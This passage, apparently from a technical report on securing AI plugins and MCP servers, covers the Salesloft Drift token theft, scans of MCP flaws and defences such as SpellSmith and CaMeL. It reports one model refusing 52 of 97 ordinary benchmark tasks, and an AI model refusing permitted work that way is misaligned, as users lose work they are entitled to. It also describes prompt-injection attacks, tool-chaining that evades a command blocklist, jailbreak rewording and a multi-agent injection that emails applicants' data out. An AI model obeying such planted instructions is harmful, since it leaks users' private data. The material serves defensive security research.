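Several companies keep such lists, and people have posted on their support forums about applications being rejected. In *Requesting redirect URI allowlist for MCP DCR*, the developer of an AI product called Fieldwork asks Intercom, which makes customer service software, to add an address that Intercom's MCP server had rejected. In *Vercel MCP OAuth fails*, users of the code editor Cursor who could not log in to the hosting company Vercel were told that Vercel hadn't listed Cursor's address and that Cursor could do nothing about it. Blanco reports similar complaints about Atlassian. GitHub requires each application to register separately,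 and users of an unregistered one have to create an access token by hand, which is more work and tends to give broader access.

These lists also give established companies some power over newcomers. Cursor is well known enough to get a reply, but a small developer may wait weeks for each service, even though MCP was meant to let any application connect to any server.

Stream Vessel, which runs an MCP server, introduced a middle option in November 2026. Any client can still register with any address, but each user keeps a personal list of up to ten trusted addresses. The server checks the list at login, after it has identified the user. An attacker's link fails for Dana unless she has added the attacker's address herself. A persuasive phishing message might get her to do that, but she would have to do much more than click. The drawback is that she has to recognise and enter an address that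 most people never see.

A looser list avoids much of the harm. Obsidian found servers that accept localhost, the special addresses of known desktop applications such as `cursor://`, and approved websites. Most desktop applications can connect to such a server without approval, and only web-based ones need it. An attacker would first have to get a malicious program onto the victim's computer, which is far harder than sending a link.

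A server like Square's, which can reach bank details, can reasonably turn away some legitimate applications. A server that offers public documentation has little reason to do so. Even with a list, both kinds of server still need to check that the same browser gave consent and finished the login. That check would have stopped the attack on Square, including through the old registrations, without blocking any legitimate clients.

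## The theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent

Square's server lacked the login checks that protect a token while it is being issued. The application then has to store the token, and an attacker who breaks into the store can take it without getting anyone to click a link. Unlike most of the cases so far, the Drift case was a real attack. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

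Drift chats with visitors to a company's website, mostly for sales teams. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Customers could authorize these connections through OAuth, and Drift kept the resulting access tokens so that it could use the connections at any time.

The attacker bypassed the Drift chatbot, stole its access tokens and used them to send Salesforce valid queries. The attack did not involve tricking a language model or passing a malformed argument to a tool, and Google's report on it, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The attack is still a case of insecure plugin design, because Drift held long-lived tokens with broad access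 for hundreds of customers, which determined how much damage one break-in could do.

### From a GitHub account to customers' data

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response business, to investigate. The findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Google's report give this sequence:

1. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs.
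2. The attacker searched for secrets and took environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys.
3. The attacker entered Drift's systems on AWS and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services.
4. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
5. The attacker searched the exported data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.
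6. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or Drift's AWS systems. The stolen environment variables may explain the AWS access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern in which attackers find a key in a software company's code, use it to enter the company's cloud systems, and find customers' tokens there, but it doesn't say this happened at Drift.

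### Five days in Cloudflare's Salesforce account

Cloudflare (2025), a web infrastructure company, published a detailed log of the attacker's activity. The company had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and it kept its customer support cases in Salesforce.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
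| 13th, 19:33 | Examined the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and checked Salesforce's limits on requests |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide it |

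Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. The attacker had taken contact details, subject lines and correspondence, but no attachments. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords, logs or access tokens into their messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens it had issued to customers. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

One chat agent's token therefore exposed credentials for other companies' accounts. Larsen and colleagues believe collecting credentials was the attacker's main aim. On 9 August, before first logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tested a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from but says the attacker may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

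### Revocation came after the theft

The attacker took Cloudflare's data on 17 August. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August.

Salesloft initially said the attack had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

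Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected services to Drift with API keys they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke each key in the service that issued it.

### What the figure of 700 counts

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". For example, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes more than 700 organisations as compromised. Okta, which sells login services, was itself a target but lost no data. The figure is therefore better read as a count of organisations at risk than of confirmed thefts. CyberScoop reported that nearly 40 companies, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors, had publicly disclosed that the attack had involved them.

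The attacker's identity is also unclear. Google calls the attacker UNC6395, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) distinguishes this group from UNC6040, which deceived Salesforce users over the phone. Some victims of the phone calls received extortion demands in the name of ShinyHunters, a criminal group. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes both campaigns to ShinyHunters.

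### Why stored tokens are a concentrated target

The attacker stole both access tokens and refresh tokens from Drift. An access token often expires within hours, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token without asking the user to log in again. Refresh tokens can last for months.

Stolen tokens also let a thief avoid multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A customer's administrator completes that check when connecting Drift, and Drift can then use the token without repeating the check. Anyone who steals the token can do the same if the service doesn't verify who is presenting it.

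Drift was one connection among many for each customer, but a single company stored the tokens of hundreds of customers. Breaking into that company was probably far easier for an attacker than breaking into each customer separately.

Customers have little way to judge how well a vendor protects the access tokens it stores. Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

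Attackers repeated the approach with other business software. In October 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. In June 2026 they reached customers' Salesforce data through Klue, a market intelligence platform. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue identified the intrusion on 12 June. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 22 June at least five cybersecurity firms had confirmed that the breach had affected them.

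### The address check that worked at Okta

Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from certain network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

The restriction was possible because Drift published the IP addresses it used and Salesforce let customers limit access by address. The same check would probably have worked at Cloudflare, since both login addresses in its log are on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses.

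This is unusually good evidence for a defence because it comes from a real attack, although it relies on Okta's own account. But David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting up the restriction can take days or weeks of testing, and many software vendors don't offer it. It might also have failed if the attacker had sent the queries from inside Drift's AWS systems, because the queries could then have come from an approved address.

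### Tokens that work only for their holder

A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token useless on its own by tying each token to a cryptographic key:

1. The application creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key when it requests a token.
2. The login service links the token to the public key.
3. For each request, the application uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting.
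4. The service receiving the request uses the public key to check the signature. It rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong.

Someone who has stolen only the token can't produce the signature. PKCE uses a similar idea to protect the authorization code during login, whereas DPoP protects the token afterwards. Mutual TLS is an alternative to DPoP that ties the token to a certificate the application presents when it connects.

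Bradbury argues that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack. That depends on where Drift would have kept the private keys. If Drift had stored them beside the tokens, the attacker could have taken both. Keeping each key in separate hardware, or in a service that signs requests without releasing the key, would prevent this, although an intruder might still be able to request signatures while inside Drift's systems. The intruder would then have to stay there to use the tokens, which would give Salesloft more chance to notice.

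Drift's customers could not have introduced this protection alone, because both Drift and the services it connected to would have had to support it.

### Scope, lifetime and unused connections

Narrower token permissions would have reduced what the attacker could take, even without stopping the break-in. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which should not require permission to export the text of every support case. In the Drift Email theft, a limit on access confined the attacker to the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so Drift held no token for Sophos's Salesforce data.

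Shortening the life of access tokens is less certain to help. It achieves little if the attacker also has the refresh token, so that has to expire or change as well. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account every week. Four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the export, so a weekly replacement would have had about a two-in-three chance of happening in that time. But the export took three minutes, and a faster attacker could have finished it on the first day. The attacker might also have stolen the new secret, since Salesloft says the intrusion lasted until 5 September.

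Deleting unused connections is simpler. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August after checking that nothing still depended on it. The attacker used that token to take customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, a week after the thefts had ended. By contrast, Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its connections in April. Zscaler's caution was understandable, but the company could have disabled the token in July and restored the connection if something stopped working.

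For a connection like Drift's, I would prioritize address restrictions and narrower scope. Customers can often set both themselves, and neither depends on detecting a theft before the attacker uses the token. Mandiant recommends combining all these measures, including separate credentials for each integration so that one stolen credential can't open several connections.

### Context.ai and Vercel in 2026

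A similar theft in 2026 affected the hosting company Vercel through an AI product it had never officially adopted. The product was Context.ai's office suite, whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. Trend Micro reports that malware infected a system at Context.ai around February. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS systems and shut those systems down. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only in April that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens. One of these tokens belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

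The attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and the company's internal systems. Vercel (2026) found that the attacker had read environment variables belonging to a limited subset of customers. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading their values back, but they could still contain passwords and keys.

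In the Vercel breach, as at Drift, the attacker took stored tokens from an AI vendor's cloud systems and used them to look for more credentials. Drift's tokens gave direct access to many companies' customer records, while one employee's token was enough to start a chain of break-ins at Vercel. A company that has approved Drift can restrict Drift's connection to its systems, but Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer and may not have known that the connection existed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends preventing employees from authorizing unverified applications themselves. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant broad permissions.

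## How common these faults are

The cases so far were found because a researcher examined a particular product or an attacker broke into one, so they can't show how common such faults are. Several teams have since examined thousands of public MCP servers. Their headline figures range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because the teams counted different things. This work mostly concerns what tools do with their arguments and results, though Zhou and colleagues also measured login flaws on live servers.

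### How static analysis follows data

Nobody can read 15,000 repositories by hand, so most of the studies begin with static analysis, in which a program examines source code without running it. Suppose Mailroom had a tool for listing the attachments in a folder:

```python
def list_attachments(folder):
    command = "ls " + folder
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The analysis marks `folder` as untrusted because the model supplies it. The second line copies `folder` into `command`, so `command` becomes untrusted too. The third line passes `command` to a function that runs it in a shell. Because an untrusted value has reached a dangerous function unchecked, the program reports a possible command injection. If the code first compared `folder` with a list of permitted folders, a good analyser would drop the report.

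Real servers are harder to follow because many receive every tool call in one general function and pass the arguments through several files before using them. A scanner designed for ordinary websites may not recognise a tool's parameter as outside input. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried four existing scanners on 32 known flaws in MCP servers. The best found 11, and CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, found one.

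False alarms from scanners are just as much of a problem. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran two MCP scanners on 130 servers that experts had judged free of the relevant flaws. The scanners raised alarms on 43.1% and 24.6% of the servers. A raw count of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how common these faults are until someone has checked the alerts.

### From 17,558 alerts to 93 flaws

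TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, used language models to do the reading. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe how they narrowed down the results from 19,077 open-source repositories:

1. An agent running Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. It flagged every potential issue, although its instructions told it not to.
2. A second agent with the same model removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000.
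3. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
4. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

The 93 make up 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled alerts. Missing authentication didn't count as a flaw, because most MCP servers lack it. More than half of the 438 failed the review because the agent had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it would report an SQL injection that let a caller change data that the server already let callers change.

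Oliveira and Fiser then apply the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. This is wrong because 4.1% is a share of alerts, not repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 alerts they sampled from gives a little over 600 flaws, in fewer repositories because some contain several. The true number could still be higher, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 alerts that the third agent discarded, and some of those were probably real.

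### Unsafe flows in 87 servers

The May 2026 study by Hou and colleagues used conventional static analysis, with a language model only for unclear cases. After removing archived projects, copies and software that wasn't a server, they had 15,452 repositories from three MCP directories. They looked for unsafe flows in which an argument from a tool call could reach a dangerous function, as in the Mailroom example, or outside content could pass through the server back to the model.

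One confirmed flaw was in a text editor's file-viewing tool, which also listed folders. The code checked only that the path was absolute before putting it into a shell command. In another case, a server fetched security reports from a public website and ran part of the response as code, so whoever controlled that response could control the server, even if the user's request was harmless.

The analysis produced 549 groups of possible flaws in 424 servers. The researchers reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 flows in 87 servers, or 0.6% of the repositories. In 122 of the rejected groups, the caller could not control where a request went. The 0.6% is a minimum, because the reviewers kept only flaws they were ready to report to a developer, and the analysis covered faults in authentication and authorization only when they appeared as unsafe flows.

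### The 92.3% of tools that did not sanitize outside content

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how much they could learn from a tool's public description alone. Their program, MCPSEC, uses the tool's name, description and parameters to predict how data moves through it and whether an outsider's text could reach the model. They tested it on 177 tools from 20 popular servers, including GitHub's and Supabase's.

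MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. The researchers then read the code of those 143 and found that 132 (92.3%) returned outside content without any step to remove instructions from it. Of the other 11, five filtered content partially and six did so effectively. The 92.3% excludes the 34 tools that MCPSEC did not flag, so the known share of all 177 is 75%.

Lack of sanitization doesn't always make a tool vulnerable. When the researchers ran the 143 tools, 104 returned text that could still carry an instruction. Most of the others returned only data such as identifiers or status messages. In controlled tests, the researchers confirmed that 95 tools were vulnerable, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them. The other 82 tools aren't known to be safe, because the researchers could not ethically or practically test some of them.

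A tool counts as "vulnerable" here if an outsider's text can reach the model in a form that could express an instruction, whether or not any model obeys it. Mailroom's `read_message` would qualify just for showing Dana her email. The figure is better read as a measure of how exposed agents are to prompt injection than of how badly developers write plugins. Zhang and colleagues' main advice, to return as little as the task needs, is still useful. For example, a tool that only has to report how many messages arrived should not return their text.

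### Chains of harmless-looking tools

Checking tools one at a time misses attacks that need two or more of them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can write a blocked command into a file with the first tool and run the file with the second. Neither tool's code refers to the other, so ordinary static analysis finds no connection between them.

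Their program, SCAN-MCP, extracts the code behind each tool and asks a language model whether one tool's output or side effects could feed another. Fixed rules then discard implausible chains. The team ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and it produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains.

These reports are unconfirmed. To check them, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce the 150 reports about them in an isolated environment. They succeeded with 105 of 130 reports on single tools and 19 of 20 on chains, or 83% overall. When they ran the last tool in each of the 19 chains by itself, it never produced the harmful effect, which is good evidence that these attacks depended on the combination of tools.

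Zha and colleagues warn against treating the total of 27,123 reports as a measure of prevalence, so 83% of it, or some 22,000, is not a reliable count of flaws. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, against 2.7 in the full collection, and none of its chain reports came from servers with 50 or more tools, which supplied 31% of the chain reports overall. SCAN-MCP also misses flaws. When the researchers simply gave a language model the code of the same 100 servers, they confirmed 44 single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP had not reported.

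### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Even studies that look for similar faults define them differently. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new flaws by getting an AI agent to trigger each one. They excluded tools designed to run commands. Zha and colleagues count a command tool with no restrictions as a flaw, so the same server could be considered flawed in one study but not in the other.

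Public records don't establish how common these faults are either. In February 2026, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE entries and kept 24 as genuine MCP flaws, partly because "MCP" has other meanings. That same month, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 116 entries and kept 35, though it accepted only flaws in open-source servers.

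In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent test requests to 414 live servers on the public internet and reported 68 flaws to the servers' maintainers.

| Study | What the researchers checked | What counted as a fault | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI alerts | Exploitable flaw, excluding missing authentication | 93 alerts (4.1%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | Unsafe flow of data into or out of a server | 118 flows in 87 servers (0.6%) |
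| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Command injection, SSRF or path traversal that an agent can trigger | 106 flaws |
| Zhang and colleagues | 177 tools on 20 servers | Outside text that can carry instructions to the model | 95 tools (54%) |
| Zha and colleagues | 150 reports on 100 servers | Harmful effect reproduced in isolation | 124 reports (83%) |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaw confirmed on the running server | 68 flaws |

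The 4.1% and 54% figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of tools. Adding up the flaws could count some of them more than once, because several studies drew on the same directories and may have found some of the same flaws.

Two of the studies allow a rough comparison by server. Hou and colleagues confirmed a flaw in 0.6% of their servers. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 chains in nine of 100 servers, so at least 9% of their sample was vulnerable, not counting flaws in single tools. The second rate is probably higher more because Zha and colleagues used a wider definition and inspected a small sample more closely than because the code differed in quality.

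Some repositories are weekend experiments that nobody ever ran for anyone else, but a percentage of repositories gives them the same weight as a server with thousands of users. Live servers can also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla found on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. Of the 41 that Padilla's scanner rated most dangerous, only nine were gone. Some vulnerable servers were still running although their developers had abandoned the code.

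Studies of public code miss plugins whose code is unpublished. When Zhang and colleagues checked the official MCP registry, 3,007 of its 18,770 servers (16%) had a remote address but no published code. Padilla's method could reach some of these servers, but not servers that run only on a user's own computer.

### Which faults the studies find most often

The studies all found that developers often pass a tool's arguments to powerful operations without checking them. Of the 53 disclosed flaws that Shi and colleagues collected from 45 servers, 27 were command injection and nine were path traversal. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution also make up most of the 24 flaws in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*. Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 flows, 111 of which led to code execution.

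The studies differ more on SQL injection. It was the most common type in TrendAI's sweep, at 26% of the 93 flaws, ahead of remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%. Shi and colleagues found only two cases among their 53. Sun and colleagues found none because their program doesn't look for it.

Each program finds the kinds of fault it was built to find. It can search code for the names of dangerous functions, such as those that run shell commands, but a missing permission check like Asana's leaves no code to search for. The counts therefore probably understate access control faults compared with input validation faults.

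### Whether AI-written code is worse

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that developers used AI to write code in at least 20% of the repositories and report signs of it in 42.6% of those with exploitable flaws. On its face, that means AI-written code is more likely to be vulnerable.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The 42.6% comes from code features that the researchers associate with AI, such as emoji, decorative dividers and excessive error handling, but people write those too. The share of all repositories with such a feature ranged from about 8% to 50%, depending on which feature they counted. The comparison is therefore fair only if they applied the same test to both groups, and they don't spell out the test behind the 42.6%. Large projects are also more likely to contain both emoji and mistakes because they have more code.

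Their other measure suggests the opposite. GitHub's records showed activity by AI coding bots in 8.3% of all the repositories but in only two (3%) of the 68 vulnerable ones. The sweep doesn't settle the question, because two is a very small count and the records miss AI-written code that people paste in under their own names.

### How quickly maintainers made repairs

Shi and colleagues studied flaws that, when fixed, were repaired an average of 37.3 days after public disclosure. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so the average repair time for all the flaws will be longer than 37 days. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 reports as a high priority, replied to another nine without fixing the problem, and ignored three.

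Four of the 41 fixes the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable. Markdownify, one of the servers they discuss, converts web pages to text and would fetch internal addresses. Its developer added a check for private addresses, but a user then pointed out ways around it. The average fix changed about 204 lines in three files, which may explain some of the delay, although one or two large rewrites could have raised that average considerably.

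Padilla also got mixed responses. Some developers fixed a flaw within 24 hours, and others didn't answer for weeks. Many of the developers were individuals with no security contact. Larger vendors can be hard to persuade too. Zha and colleagues reported a chain in a popular browser automation server that could upload a private file to an attacker's website. The vendor first called it out of scope, then fixed the upload tool about two weeks later.

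### The missing count of attacks

None of these studies measured how often attackers exploit the faults. The researchers read code, ran copies of servers in isolation or sent limited test requests to live ones, and these methods don't show whether attackers had already exploited a fault. To find out, researchers would need logs from the people who run the servers, and hobbyists may not keep any.

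The number of flaws is a poor measure of risk, partly because some are much harder to exploit than others. Sun and colleagues found that agents often rewrote a harmful argument into a harmless one before sending it, and one of their attacks took eight rounds of rewording. An attacker who can reach the server directly avoids that obstacle. Attacks can also succeed without any flaw of the kind scanning programs detect, as in the Drift thefts.

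## Defences and the evidence for them

The OWASP entry that defined insecure plugin design in 2023 also recommends seven ways to prevent it. OWASP lists them together, but they act at different points between the model and the backend.

| Where the defence acts | What OWASP recommends |
|---|---|
| The tool's parameters | Separate parameters with checks on type and range; OWASP's standard rules for validating input; close inspection of any free text a tool can't do without |
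| The plugin's credentials | Least privilege and as few functions as possible; OAuth or API keys, so that the backend can tell a plugin's request from the user's own |
| The user's approval | Manual confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin |
| The system that decides which calls may run | Nothing specific |

The other two recommendations, to test plugins thoroughly and to follow OWASP's guidance on web interfaces, mainly support the parameter and credential checks. OWASP was describing applications that had no control over when a plugin ran, which may be why it gives no advice on deciding which calls to allow. Much of the newer research is about that decision.

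### One tool rewritten

Suppose Mailroom's developer adds a tool for forwarding old messages and gives it a single text field:

```python
def forward(request):
    message_id, recipient = request.split(" to ")
    mail.send(to=recipient, content=store.fetch(message_id))
```

The developer expects the model to write something like "msg_48213 to priya.nair@example.com", but the code doesn't check that it has. The recipient could be a list of five hundred addresses. The message could belong to another customer, because `store` connects through an account that can read everyone's mail. A safer version looks like this:

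```python
class Forward(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    message_id: str = Field(pattern=r"^msg_[0-9]{1,12}$")
    recipient: EmailStr

ALLOWED_DOMAINS = {"example.com"}

def forward(arguments, user):
    call = Forward.model_validate(arguments)
    domain = call.recipient.rsplit("@", 1)[1].lower()
    if domain not in ALLOWED_DOMAINS:
        raise PermissionError("Recipient not allowed")
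    message = store.fetch(call.message_id, owner=user.id)
    mail.send(to=call.recipient, content=message, token=user.token)
```

The `Forward` class, written with the Python library Pydantic, replaces the free text with typed parameters. It accepts one message identifier in a fixed format and one email address, and rejects any extra field. The allowed list then limits recipients to Dana's company.

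The last two lines check Dana's rights. The value of `user` comes from her login session, so the model can't change it. The store returns the message only if she owns it, and the email goes out with her own access token, so the mail provider can also reject it.

The same approach prevents one of OWASP's attack scenarios, in which a weather plugin lets the request supply the address of the weather service. An attacker can substitute the address of their own site and feed its text to the model. If the developer hard-codes the address and accepts only the city as a parameter, the attacker can't direct the plugin to another site.

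When a tool must accept free text, OWASP suggests a second layer that turns the text into typed calls and checks each one. This is harder for a tool that accepts whole SQL statements, so Pedro and colleagues relied on other measures, such as restricted accounts and rewritten queries.

### A valid address can still be the attacker's

The allowed list would not stop an attacker who can read mail at an `example.com` address, such as a contractor or someone who has broken into a colleague's mailbox. Dana also has to write to her landlord, and if the developer adds `gmail.com` to the list so that she can, anyone with a free Gmail account can receive her mail. A list of exact addresses would be stricter, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

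InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted outbound routes in Anthropic's own products were among the failures that led the company to revise its designs.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flowsh* why a fixed list is either unsafe or too strict. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but not if the requested address contains private data. They tested a sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands) with restrictions modelled on Claude Code's. It reduced the share of office tasks an agent completed from 94.1% to 76.5%. Three of 39 attacks still succeeded, all by changing a settings file the agent was allowed to write.

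Some defences rely on the model to judge whether Dana or a stranger chose an address, others track where the data came from, and others prompt the user to confirm the address.

### SpellSmith's warnings to the model

Shi and colleagues found that tool descriptions rarely mention security. Of 1,856 tools on 100 MCP servers, 65% had a description that only stated the tool's basic function, and 7% had one that included security restrictions. Their program, SpellSmith, adds the missing warnings without changing the server's code:

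1. It reads the tool's name, description and schema, and estimates which sensitive operations the tool performs and which parameters could carry hostile text.
2. It adds a warning to the description, with the kinds of request the model should refuse.
3. Before a call runs, the model reviews it against the user's request and the warning, and can change or abandon it.

The test used 792 attack prompts based on real flaws, covering 130 tools on 45 servers. The researchers varied the prompts using ten jailbreak strategies, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now old. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

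| Tool description | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about such flaws | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

With both parts, one prompt out of 792 succeeded. The review accounted for most of the reduction, since it cut the success rate to 3.16% even with unchanged descriptions.

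Warning GPT-4o about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as warning it about the right one. The warnings may have made it more likely to refuse any request, including legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues didn't test ordinary tasks, so the effect on those tasks is unknown.

They also didn't measure the extra processing required, but there must be some, because each review takes the model an extra turn and the model has to read longer descriptions. Among the existing tools, descriptions with security restrictions averaged 264 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against 15 for basic ones.

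The main objection to SpellSmith is that it relies on the model to obey a warning that nothing enforces. The flaw remains in the server, so an attacker can exploit it by persuading the model to ignore the warning or by sending requests directly to the server.

Shi and colleagues don't answer this directly. They describe SpellSmith as a conservative warning signal that complements other defences, intended for servers whose code is unavailable, hard to audit or undesirable to change. They also argue, correctly, that code repairs are often incomplete, but a developer can correct an incomplete repair, and the correction then applies to every caller. SpellSmith is a reasonable stopgap for someone who depends on another company's server. The paper's claim that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairing the code goes too far, because the experiment didn't include any repaired servers.

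### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models. A planning model has access to the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reading model sees untrusted text but has no tools. For Dana's original request, the planning model would write a short program before anyone had opened an email:

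```python
emails = search_messages(query="Lisbon lease", days=7)
summary = reading_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to="priya.nair@example.com",
             subject="Lisbon lease: this week", body=summary)
```

An instruction hidden in one of the emails could make the summary false, but it couldn't change Priya's address or add another `send_message` call, because the program is already fixed. CaMeL also records which data each value depends on, so a policy can block a call that would send private data to someone not authorised to read it.

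Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap in this protection when one agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, a database agent fetched job applicants' records that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of the records in its request to a messaging agent. All three agents used CaMeL, but the messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

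Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. Its software refuses any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output.

CaMeL and multi-CaMeL were tested on 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and messaging, and on 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and none with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

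| Model | Neither | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either CaMeL or multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% without CaMeL, 82.1% with CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL.

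Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If an email reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow the paths in that program. Developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns, since the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

CaMeL's drawbacks tend to be smaller for stronger models, but so does its measured benefit. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model is immune, because a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends more on its guarantee than on these attack rates.

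The guarantee has limits. The researchers acknowledge that CaMeL's software can miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a value. They also tested CaMeL without any data policies, so the results show whether planted text could add a call, but not whether a planned call could send private data to the wrong person.

### Labels that travel with the data

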